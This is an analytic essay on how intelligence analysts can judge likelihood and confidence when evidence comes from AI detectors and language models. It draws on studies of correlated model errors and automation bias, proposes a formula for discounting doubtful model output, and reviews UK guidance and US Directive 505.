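Errors in forecasting seem even more strongly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions about future events. Some of that correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome, because a surprising event then gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction, even if they worked separately. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem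 by using numerical estimates, and still reports correlations of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around the same wrong value, so averaging 30 of them typically removed almost none of the error.

Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 models to test how much mixing model families reduces shared errors. With one method, pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The models' own error rates mattered more than their family. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by combining strong and weak models, but a vote among the three strong models alone was more accurate.

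Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Every current model seems to fail on some problems for the same reason, and a unanimous answer to those problems is worthless.

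An agency could measure the correlation between detectors' errors on its own cases, but this becomes harder as the models improve. If two detectors each err 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about one case in 200. A test of 300 cases would have a 22% chance of finding no shared errors, which could easily lead the agency to believe that the detectors were independent.

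Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the true answers. An analyst asks both models whether a statement is true, and separately whether its opposite is true. For an intercepted order, the two statements might be "this order permits an attack" and "this order does not permit an attack". If both models label both statements true, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models consistently label only the false statement true, so passing it adds only a little support.

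### Agreement that an opponent has arranged

Intelligence analysts faced similar problems long before they used AI models. They call hiding the truth from a source "denial" and giving the source false information "deception". India did both in 1998, when it hid its preparations for nuclear tests from American satellites, partly by working at night. The satellites worked as designed, but India knew roughly when they would pass.

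Human sources can mislead in the same way without lying. If two agents report that Sylvania will invade on Friday, and both heard it from the same colonel, the analyst should count them as one source. Counting them as two is a mistake that analysts call circular reporting, and they try to prevent it by tracing each report to its origin. Two language models may give the same answer because both learned it from the same web page, among trillions of words of undisclosed training text. The analyst usually cannot trace the answer to that page, so should not assume that the models are independent sources when they agree.

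Skilled deceivers exploit the habit of looking for corroboration. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy landing craft to persuade Germany that the main attack would come at Calais. These sources corroborated each other because one staff had planned them all. An opponent may not need such coordination against models that share a weakness, since one disguise or planted story could fool several of them.

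To rate a human source, an analyst asks whether the opponent knows about the source, could control what the source reports, and would benefit if the report were believed. The same questions apply to a model. Sylvania may know which detector the agency uses, have a copy to practise on, or have written some of the text that a language model learned from. If the answers are yes, the analyst should have less confidence in the model's output, even if its test results are excellent. A report from an agent in the clearing should then restore more confidence than a second detector's agreement, provided that Sylvania does not control the agent.

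Sylvania's motive also changes with events. In an ordinary month, an image without alerts is good evidence that a clearing contains no launchers. The same result from the same detector deserves less confidence in the week before a possible invasion, because Sylvania then has much more to gain from it.

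## Do analysts mistake a model's certainty for strong evidence?

A launcher detector may still give a score of 95% when its result deserves less confidence than usual, as in the week before a possible invasion. An analyst who takes that score as a sign of strong evidence will not lower their confidence accordingly.

### What the mistake is

An analyst makes this mistake by treating a high model score, or fluent and assured prose, as evidence that a judgment has a sound basis. For example, an analyst might see a detector's 95% score and write "We have high confidence that there is a launcher in the clearing". If people have tested the detector on similar images, the score is a reasonable starting point for the likelihood. Confidence depends on how many images they checked, how closely those images resemble this one, and whether a source outside the detector supports the alert, and the score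 includes none of this information. An analyst who bases both likelihood and confidence on the score is merging two assessments for which UK government guidance uses separate frameworks.

A language model's prose can mislead in the same way. The model might write that a convoy's make-up "clearly indicates" an attack. When a colleague writes "clearly", other analysts know roughly how much she has read and how often she exaggerates. They don't know this about the model, which could produce the same phrase from one weak report or from thirty good ones.

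Analysts can also mistake a model's uncertainty for weak evidence. Suppose a detector gives a blurred vehicle a score of 55%, and 400 earlier checks show that flags with this score are right about 55% of the time. An analyst who reads 55% as weak evidence would rate confidence as low. A minister might then order more work on the picture, even though no more information can be extracted from it.

Psychologists study a broader error called automation bias, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe in *What is Human in Judgment?* as relying on an automated system more than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. A person commits an error of commission by acting on the system's wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice even when there is evidence that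 it does better than the alternatives.

Both tendencies can kill people. During the Iraq war, the Patriot air-defence system misidentified allied aircraft as hostile and its operators accepted the error, killing American and British airmen. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

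Experiments on automation bias are only indirect evidence about whether analysts mistake a model's certainty for strong sourcing. Someone can rely too much on a detector that shows no score, and an analyst can misread a score but reject the alert for another reason.

### Reading likelihood and confidence without AI

Readers struggle with confidence ratings even when no AI model is involved. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave participants descriptions of three overseas military operations, with analytic judgments that stated a likelihood and a confidence level. Participants estimated the likelihood numerically and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. The first experiment had 275 participants and the second had 796.

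Duke compared four ways of presenting a judgment: words alone, words with a table of the numerical range for each likelihood word, words with a table whose ranges changed with the confidence level, and words with a confidence-adjusted range in the sentence itself. Numerical ranges helped participants interpret likelihood, but none of the formats helped them interpret confidence. Participants did not correctly adjust the width of their estimates or their decisions to the confidence level.

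In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke also explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and participants' approval of the operation matched the confidence level more closely. This fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's finding that officials use information about the evidence when someone writes it out for them. It also suggests that the words "moderate confidence" alone would do little to correct the impression left by a precise 95%.

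Professionals also disagree about likelihood words. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets how likely 12 people were to belong to an insurgent group. A chart linked each person to the group, and one version labeled every link with a likelihood term.

"Remote chance" means no more than about 5% on the British scale, but participants' readings ran from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%. The median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, above the British range, which ends just below 50%. Across eight terms, the highest and lowest readings were on average 64 percentage points apart. When a term appeared twice, participants gave it the same number 84% of the time, so most of the spread came from consistent differences between people. Participants were reading in a second language,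 which may have widened the spread.

Two other versions of the chart showed likelihood by the thickness or darkness of the links. Without any instructions, 93% of participants took a thicker link to mean a higher probability, and 81% took a darker link to mean this. If analytic software draws a thick line because it has found many reports about a connection, analysts may conclude that the connection is probable, even if most of the reports contradict it. Dhami and colleagues did not test confidence ratings, so their results do not show how people would read a display of evidence quality.

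For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior users of military intelligence, most of them Norwegian generals or admirals, and eight Norwegian analysts. The officers generally felt that statements of confidence lacked transparency about where the ratings came from, and one described "a lack of a disciplined approach" to producing them. Officers and analysts agreed that it was important to know if further collection could lead to a different decision. These interviews from 2019 show what users find difficult, but not how often they misread a report.

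Officials also tend to be too sure of their own estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) documents this with more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. People who are overconfident themselves may not notice when a model's stated confidence is too high.

### How a model's prose affects readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge a language model from its writing alone. They recruited 301 people in the United States through a website for paid studies. Participants read a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers had calculated a model score for each answer but did not show it to participants.

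In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. They tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the hidden scores did.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with openings that expressed low, medium or high certainty. Participants' estimates changed with both length and expressed certainty. Longer explanations made them more certain even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers matched the opening to the hidden score, so that a doubtful answer began by expressing doubt, participants became better at judging accuracy.

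Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' scores ranged widely, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right could overestimate its accuracy on these questions even if they read the answers carefully. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, whereas an analyst who covers Sylvania's army could spot some bad answers without help.

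The experiment measured judgments of likelihood but not of confidence. Participants estimated the chance that an answer was right, and the explanation's length and wording affected that estimate without good reason. But Steyvers and colleagues did not ask them how good the evidence behind each answer was. Participants may well have assumed that a long explanation meant careful research, as it might from a colleague, or they may instead have found the longer text more persuasive.

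Even when the wording matches the score, the reader still depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. With a score of typical quality, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

### Advice from an algorithm in military tasks

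Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' decisions also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

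In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched the quality of its advice.

All West Point cadets are trained in military decisions and in working with AI. The researchers think this training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they arrived. About 45% of those invited by email took part, for a very small amount of course credit, and the less careful students may have ignored the invitation. The result is still useful evidence against the idea that military people will inevitably defer to a machine.

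Kahn and colleagues cite an older, less reassuring finding. In a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. For an intelligence agency, a good track record is the best reason to rely on a detector, but it also gives analysts little practice at catching the detector's mistakes. They may then miss the first serious one, perhaps when Sylvania starts using a new kind of netting.

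### A scorecard based on Directive 203

Software could help analysts judge the basis of a model's output by showing them more about that output. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the nine tradecraft standards of Directive 203 into a checklist for AI systems, called MAST. A system earns 0 to 3 points on each standard. For example, a program that summarises reports would score well on separating information from judgment if it stated how many reports each summary used and linked to them. Much of the scorecard rewards clear documentation, so a program could earn a high total without being very accurate.

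Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested software designed this way with professionals. They built a face-matching program and a program that summarised news reports. Each program had one version with features designed to satisfy the nine standards and a plainer version that worked more like a black box. Each participant used only one version, rated it from 1 to 4 on each standard, for a total between 9 and 36, and answered a trust questionnaire with a seven-point scale.

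| | Face matching, fuller | Face matching, plainer | Summaries, fuller | Summaries, plainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% right | 75% right | report score 2.82 | report score 3.33 |

In the face-matching study, 146 airport security officers decided whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw the program's answer and could change their own. The program was right on more than 95% of the 40 easy pairs but only about 60% of the 40 difficult ones, many of which showed siblings. The fuller version also displayed a model score and offered details about the program's performance.

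Officers who used the fuller version trusted the program more, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and considered it less risky. They also spent two seconds longer on each pair. Their accuracy was two percentage points higher, but not significantly so, and the results are compatible with anything from no improvement to a gain of about four points. By these rough figures, the program alone would have been right on about 78% of the pairs, so officers who had its help did no better than the program alone.

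In the summaries trial, 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to search news reports from a fictional city, work out the cause of a terrorist threat, and write 250 words about it. The reports contained several plausible false leads. Four researchers scored each analyst's account against the known answer.

Analysts found the fuller version significantly more credible and rated it higher on questions about its purpose. Their general trust was also higher, but not significantly. Those who used the plainer version wrote slightly better reports on average, though chance could easily explain the difference. A trial with groups of 11 and 12 can reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.2 standard deviations. The fuller version could have made reports one point better or two points worse, and the trial would probably not have shown which.

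Participants also rated the programs' accuracy. Officers gave the fuller face-matching version 2.82 out of 4 and the plainer one 2.42, although both used the same algorithm. Analysts gave the fuller summarising version 3.18 and the plainer one 1.92. These ratings may be reasonable, because each question came with a description of the relevant features, and participants may have been rating how well the program reported its accuracy. But they would also have given such ratings if they took good documentation as proof of good performance. Analysts did not rate the fuller version significantly higher on the standard for expressing uncertainty.

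Trusting the fuller version more may have been reasonable, because it let analysts open the original documents, which gives them a better basis for judgment than a summary alone. To show that the extra trust was justified, the researchers would need evidence that people relied on the program more when it was right and no more when it was wrong. The averages for trust and performance cannot provide that evidence.

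Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, describe the nine-step method used to design the summarising program. Their results come from the same 23 analysts, so they are not a second trial. They also report that analysts using the fuller version took about ten minutes longer on average, which is a drawback in an office with a morning deadline.

Cohen and colleagues also report an earlier test in which online participants watched a recorded demonstration of the software but never used it. People who saw the fuller version rated it higher on eight of the nine standards and trusted it more. Their trust came entirely from the presentation, since they had no experience of the software's successes or failures. An agency that chooses software after a supplier's demonstration could make the same judgment with as little evidence.

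### Sixteen officials in a British exercise

The officials who took part in the CETaS study were suspicious of AI. In January 2024, Hughes and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise about the security of an election with 16 senior officials from several UK government departments and agencies. The officials discussed assessments based on the outputs of a fictitious but technically plausible machine-learning classifier. The researchers wanted to see what would make the officials more willing to rely on such material.

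The officials examined the AI-derived material much more critically than they usually examine other intelligence. They were all uncomfortable with the uncertainty of a model that nobody could interpret, and asked for corroboration that people could follow. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out the cause. They would use the material to start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

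Despite this caution, only a minority of the officials assessed the evidence by asking about the system's past performance, testing, or training. The answers would distinguish a model with 400 relevant checks from one with none. An official who distrusts all AI won't be swayed by a high score, but will also give too little weight to a well-tested model.

The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same assessments from a human source. Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. It is easier to demand corroboration in a seminar than during a real crisis, when a minister is waiting.

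A finished report may also give a decision maker little reason for suspicion. Analysts and officials in the wider study generally thought that most finished reports need only say that AI was used. Analysts would remain responsible for the model's error rates and allow for them in their judgments. But if an analyst has turned a model's high score into "high confidence", a minister who sees only that rating cannot undo the mistake.

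A longer explanation might not help either. Hughes and colleagues report a concern that detailed information about a tool could lead decision makers to give the tool more weight and disregard other sources. That would fit the scorecard trials, in which more information about a program raised trust without clearly improving performance.

### What practitioners argued in 2026

Two essays on the CIA's website this year argue that modern analytic software can weaken analysts' judgment. Neither reports an experiment. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Pfaff, who works at the National Intelligence University, expects some analysts to accept such text uncritically when they are short of time. She also argues that a model can influence how an analyst frames a problem before there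 is any conclusion to check.

In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a related argument about digital systems in general. Edmondson worries that platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This argument is hard to test because the damage rarely appears as an immediate error, so a period without visible mistakes would not count against it.

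Pfaff recommends marking what AI contributed to a product, recording the prompts, and reviewing cases where AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. She also suggests combining several models with human judgment, although errors the models share would limit the benefit.

The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that, according to Michael Ellis, CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. The article lists how much confidence should accompany these insights as an unresolved practical question.

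### How much of the evidence comes from working analysts

Very few participants in these studies are professional intelligence analysts. The table covers the studies in which participants responded to the output of a real or invented model.

| Study | Participants | Working intelligence analysts | What differed between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 US adults | none | wording and length of explanations |
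| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | none | human or algorithm, and its described competence |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | none | human or algorithm |
| Salehi and colleagues, faces | 146 airport security officers | none | a model score and other features together |
| Salehi and colleagues, summaries | 23 analysts | 23 | access to documents and other features together |
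| Hughes and colleagues, exercise | 16 senior officials | none | no controlled comparison |

Only 23 of more than 9,700 participants were working analysts. Other analysts answered questions in the Dutch and Norwegian studies and in the CETaS study's interviews and focus groups, but none of these studies measured how analysts reacted to a model score.

The studies also disagree. Members of the public gave too much credit to fluent explanations, while cadets and senior officials were more careful. The public had little at stake and often no knowledge of the subject. The officials faced a serious decision, knew that the material came from AI, and had an audience. An analyst working alone through a queue of alerts resembles both groups in some ways, so neither result applies directly to analysts.

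Some analysts may therefore plausibly mistake a model's certainty for strong evidence, but these studies do not establish how often this happens. None varied the certainty of a model's output independently of the quality of its sources. The face-matching trial came closest to testing how a score affects professionals, but it showed the score alongside several other features and so could not isolate the score's effect.

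### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could test for this mistake by varying the model's score and its track record separately. Working analysts would read short, invented reports in which a detector has flagged a launcher with a score of either 65% or 90%. People would have checked either 20 or 400 earlier flags with that score on similar images, and the share of correct flags would match the score. For each report, the analyst would give a likelihood, the lowest and highest figures a colleague could reasonably defend, and a confidence rating with a reason.

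The Beta calculation for offices A and B is a standard for judging the answers. In this table, the spread is the standard deviation of the curve, in percentage points.

| Earlier flags checked | Score of 65% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 right; estimate 64%, spread 10.0 | 18 right; estimate 86%, spread 7.2 |
| 400 | 260 right; estimate 65%, spread 2.4 | 360 right; estimate 90%, spread 1.5 |

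Raising the score from 65% to 90% reduces the spread by about a third, so a slightly higher confidence rating would be reasonable. Raising the number of checks from 20 to 400 reduces the spread by more than three quarters. The score should therefore mainly affect the likelihood, and the number of checks should affect confidence much more than the score does.

Of the four reports, one has a 90% score with 20 checks and another has a 65% score with 400 checks. The 90% score has three times the spread of the 65% score, so an analyst who gave the first report the higher confidence rating would be mistaking the model's certainty for strong evidence.

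A second set of reports could test the effect of prose style in the same way. Each would make the same claim, either at length and with assurance or briefly and hesitantly. The claim would rest on either three independent agents or one agent whom two others had repeated. For both sets, some analysts would see the same material attributed to a human colleague. This would show whether analysts react differently to machines, which the CETaS exercise could not establish.

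The experiment would need about 50 analysts if each rated all four detector reports. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the size of the increase in trust in the face-matching trial, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between one person's ratings of different reports. If each analyst saw only one report, the researchers would need about 100 people in each group. Analysts who see all four might guess the purpose, so the researchers would have to mix those reports with unrelated ones. They could also give half the analysts a tight deadline, to test Pfaff's expectation that people under time pressure accept AI-generated content less critically.

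## How to lower stated confidence, and by how much

An analyst who doubts a model could change the likelihood, the confidence or both. The analyst should adjust the likelihood for how large the doubt is on average, and the confidence for how unsure they are about its size. This is easier to defend than leaving the likelihood alone and writing "moderate confidence", or taking a few points off everything that came from a machine, because neither of those methods gives a good reason for the confidence level or the number of points.

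### A formula for doubt about a model

Suppose a detector flags a clearing. Let p be the probability that the clearing holds a launcher if the detector works properly on this kind of image, and let q be the probability the analyst would give without the detector. Let e be the chance that the output is uninformative here, perhaps because snow has made the alerts unrelated to what is on the ground. If the output is uninformative, the analyst should fall back on q. Weighting p and q by their chances, as in the earlier calculation for an image that may not resemble the tested ones, gives

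P = (1 − e)p + eq

With p at 90%, q at 20% and e at 10%, P is 81% plus 2%, or 83%.

In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied a formula of this kind to disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be one in 1,000 if it were flawed, the overall chance is about one in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw.

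Doubt about a model limits high probabilities in the same way. Even if p were 100%, an e of 10% and a q of 20% would make P only 92%. The American scale reserves "almost certain" for probabilities of at least 95%, so the analyst would need an e of about 6% or less to use the term with the same q. A model score of 99.9% doesn't remove that limit, because e is the probability that the score is meaningless in this case.

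The formula is equivalent to P = p − e(p − q), so only the average value of e affects the likelihood. One analyst may know from long experience that e is 10%. Another may think it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, with low values more credible, so that the average is also 10%. Both should report 83%, but the second should have lower confidence because learning the true value of e could move the estimate to anywhere from 62% to 89%. If the second analyst considered every value from 2% to 40% equally credible, the average would be 21%, and the likelihood should also fall to 75%.

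The right value of e is the chance that the output is uninformative, assessed after the analyst has seen it. This may differ from the chance beforehand. Suppose a working detector flags 20% of such clearings, while one disrupted by snow flags half of them at random. If snow disrupts the detector 10% of the time, an alert raises the chance that the detector is disrupted to 22%, because disrupted detectors produce more alerts. P is then 75%. An unexpectedly large number of alerts should therefore lower the analyst's trust in each one.

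An agency needs its own rule for turning a spread into a confidence rating. It could base the rating on the width of the range of likelihoods that the analyst could defend. For example, confidence might be high for a range of up to 15 percentage points, moderate for one of up to 40, and low beyond that. Under this rule, office B's range of 73–86% would rate high, while office A's range of 57–96% and the second analyst's range of 62–89% would both rate moderate.

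These cut-offs are arbitrary until the agency compares them with how far its estimates later move. The width measures only the range of reasonable opinion, so the analyst would still have to explain in words how much direct evidence there is and whether more work could change the estimate.

### Counting each doubt once

An analyst can lower both the likelihood and the confidence because of one model without double counting, as long as a different fact justifies each reduction.

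The most common mistake with e is probably to treat it as the detector's error rate. The 90% in the example already allows for ordinary false alarms, because the analyst calculated it from how often the detector raises them. The value of e should cover only failures caused by conditions the tests did not include, such as snow, a silent update or a new kind of netting. Subtracting the false-alarm rate as well would count the same errors twice.

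Double counting can also happen as a report passes between offices. Suppose the imagery office allows for an e of 10% and sends on an estimate of 83%. An analyst in another office sees that the estimate came from AI, applies the same formula to the 83% and gets 77%. An editor does it again and gets 71%. All three acted reasonably, but together they have treated a 10% doubt as a 27% doubt. Just as easily, nobody makes the deduction because each office assumes that another one has. To prevent both mistakes, the imagery office would need to write "83%, after allowing for a 10% chance that the detector failed in snow", rather than just label the estimate "AI-derived".

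The reader may make the last deduction. A minister who sees "very likely" and "moderate confidence, because the evidence comes from AI" may read "very likely" as "likely". Analysts can discourage this by explaining in the confidence statement that the likelihood already allows for known doubts about the model.

### A single rating for accuracy and consistency

In the CETaS study, Hughes and colleagues propose a procedure for carrying technical information about a model into the finished report. The analyst starts with measurements, such as error rates at different thresholds, and facts about where the model and its training data came from. The analyst reduces these to the model's accuracy and historic consistency, then combines them into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps determine both the Probability Yardstick term and the content of the AnCR statement.

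The attraction is simplicity. An interviewee told the researchers that a report has gone wrong if its reader needs any skill to interpret it. The final step, however, throws away the distinction that the Yardstick and the AnCR exist to preserve. Consider two detectors, each tested on ten batches of 100 flags:

| | Steady detector | Erratic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flags right in nine of the batches | 83 in each | 90 in each |
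| Flags right in the tenth batch | 83 | 20 |
| Flags right overall | 83% | 83% |

If the analyst cannot tell which kind of batch a new flag belongs to, 83% is the right likelihood for both detectors. The erratic detector deserves lower confidence, because learning what went wrong in the tenth batch could move the estimate to 90% or 20%. Under the CETaS procedure, the erratic detector would get a lower "statistical confidence" rating for its inconsistency. If the analyst then wrote "likely" instead of "highly likely" because of that rating, the bad batch would be counted twice, since the 83% already includes it.

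Hughes and colleagues give no rule for combining accuracy and consistency, so two analysts could also reach different ratings from the same record. An agency could fix most of this by keeping the two measures separate, using accuracy to inform the Yardstick term and consistency to inform the AnCR statement.

The study also recommends a layered approach that would help with the loss of detail. The finished assessment stays readable for everyone, and a technical annex is available on request. The officials in the study's exercise needed different amounts of information. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one participant felt too ignorant of AI to make a decision. The study therefore also recommends short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings and formal accreditation of the AI systems that analysts use.

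### The AnCR categories applied to a model

The UK government guidance does not publish the questions in its evaluation tool, but analysts can use its three categories, unchanged, for questions about a model.

| Category | Question about the model | What a poor answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Information base | How many checked cases closely resemble this one? | The analyst knows little about e |
| Information base | Which sources did not pass through the model? | The judgment may depend on the model alone |
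| Analytical rigour | Did anyone change the input to see whether the answer changed? | The model may be repeating evidence that the analyst has already counted |
| Analytical rigour | Did anyone estimate the likelihood without the output? | Nobody knows how much the model contributed |
| Complexity and volatility | Has the subject changed its equipment or habits since the checks? | The record may no longer apply |
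| Complexity and volatility | Would the subject gain by fooling the model? | The model's errors may not be accidental |

The questions lead to specific statements, which is their main strength. "We have eighteen comparable cases, none of them since October" is much more useful to a minister than "the evidence includes AI".

Their weakness is that one fault can appear in all three categories. If Sylvania has just started to use a new kind of netting, the information base contains no cases of it, nobody has tested the detector on it, and the situation has changed. An analyst who lowered the rating in each category would count the netting three times. Because an AnCR statement can also explain how to raise confidence, the analyst could instead list each fault only under the category where the remedy lies. The netting belongs under rigour if the office could test the detector on netted vehicles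 this week, under the information base if the office first needs pictures of them, and under volatility if the only remedy is to wait until Sylvania's habits settle.

Without published weights for the categories, the answers still do not determine a rating. The analyst could use the width rule to choose between "moderate" and "low", by checking whether each poor answer widens the range of likelihoods they could defend.

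### A ceiling on confidence

An agency could instead cap confidence at moderate for any judgment that depends on one uninspected model. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an uninterpretable system should not be the sole basis for a strategic decision, which lends some support to such a cap, although they do not propose one.

An analyst can cite a ceiling when under pressure from a deadline or an impatient commander, and a reviewer can check in a minute whether the analyst followed it. A ceiling also guards against failures that nobody has thought of, which a calculation of e cannot include.

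But a fixed ceiling treats a model with a long, relevant record the same as a new one. If office B's detector is run on the same depot every morning and people have checked hundreds of its counts, moderate confidence understates what the office knows. The ceiling is also easy to evade. An analyst could add a second detector and claim that the judgment no longer depends on one model, even though the two may share most of their errors. And if most judgments come to depend on models, most will be rated "moderate", which analysts may already overuse.

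A better ceiling would rise with the record. Suppose people have followed up several searches made in conditions like the present ones, and the detector worked properly in all of them. The same reasoning that gives the 3/n rule sets an upper bound on e, and the bound gives the lowest likelihood the analyst could defend. With p at 90% and q at 20%, the results are:

| Comparable searches, all successful | 95% upper bound on e | Lowest defensible likelihood | Distance below 90% |
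|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 31 points |
| 10 | 26% | 72% | 18 points |
| 20 | 14% | 80% | 10 points |
| 60 | 5% | 87% | 3 points |

Under the 15-point rule, the ceiling would stay at moderate until the detector had succeeded in 13 comparable searches. Thirteen searches on one snowy afternoon would not be enough. For a rare event there may be no comparable searches, so the ceiling would stay at moderate.

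### Removing the model's output

An analyst can test how much a doubtful model matters by removing its output and checking whether the judgment still holds. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, makes a similar point about AI tools that draft assessments in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), written during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. McMahon observes that knowing whether a judgment would hold without key information reveals the critical features of the analysis. Hughes and colleagues likewise distinguish peripheral uses of AI from those where an error could invalidate the whole assessment.

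The formula shows what the test measures. Removing the output turns P into q, and the effect of any doubt about the model is proportional to the gap between p and q. If p is 90% and e could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, the range of defensible likelihoods depends heavily on the other evidence:

| Likelihood without the model (q) | Likelihood if e is 2% | Likelihood if e is 40% | Width of the range |
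|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| 50% | 89% | 74% | 15 points |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 27 points |

In the top row, the model gives the analyst no reason to lower confidence, however opaque it is. The rating should reflect the sources that support the 85%. In the bottom row, the judgment depends entirely on the model, and the analyst needs to explain that in the confidence statement.

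An analyst who has already seen a score of 97% will find it hard to imagine what they would have thought without it, which makes this test difficult to do honestly. Hughes and colleagues warn of this effect, called anchoring. In their example, an early AI report predicts an imminent attack and keeps influencing decision makers after human analysts have found a lower risk. The analyst should therefore write down q before opening the model's results, or a colleague who has not seen them should estimate it.

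The analyst also has to remove everything that came from the output, including any second report that merely repeats the detector's alert. If the agency sent an agent to the clearing because of the alert, the agent's report can stay, as long as the agent looked for themselves and did not know what they were supposed to find.

Removing outputs one at a time can hide how much an estimate depends on them. Suppose two detectors flag the same clearing, and the same decoy could fool both. If the analyst removes either output, the estimate stays at 85% because of the other, but removing both may lower it to 20%. Analysts should therefore remove outputs as a group when the models behind them are likely to share errors.

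Finally, the removal test shows how much depends on the model, but not how good the model is. An agency needs to know both, and the test is useful mainly because it identifies the few models whose records are worth a few hours of study before the report goes out.

### What Directive 505 requires

American analysts have had a common policy on AI since 17 January 2025, the date of the original text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*. Technical amendments followed after President Trump repealed the government's diversity policies. Several requirements of the amended version, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would supply information that an analyst needs for a confidence rating:

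- Agencies must test their AI systems for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals that each agency chooses. They must also audit the systems periodically.
- Each model must have an entry in a central registry that staff across the agencies can search, apart from entries that qualify for an exemption. The chief AI officer of the intelligence community decides what the entries contain.
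- An agency that expects a change to an AI system to do significant harm to another agency's work must give at least 30 days' notice. This could warn analysts that a track record is about to expire.
- People who receive data that AI has produced or substantially influenced must be told so, for example by a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.
- Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings.
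- Agencies must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. When relevant, they must design systems so that staff can follow Directive 203 and the separate directive on citing sources.

The directive does not explain how any of this should change a likelihood or a confidence level. It also does not require data labels to include the model's test results, so e remains unknown. If the registry listed each model's results by task and condition, analysts could look them up there.

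The exemption for public tools leaves another gap. If an analyst uses a free chatbot on the same terms as the public, and no agency has modified it, the directive's risk-management framework applies but its rules on labels, audits and traceability do not. Separate rules on sources may fill part of this gap. According to Federal News Network, an ODNI standard from December 2024 sets out how analysts must cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI. A citation lets a colleague trace the claim, but it doesn't show how accurate the chatbot has been.

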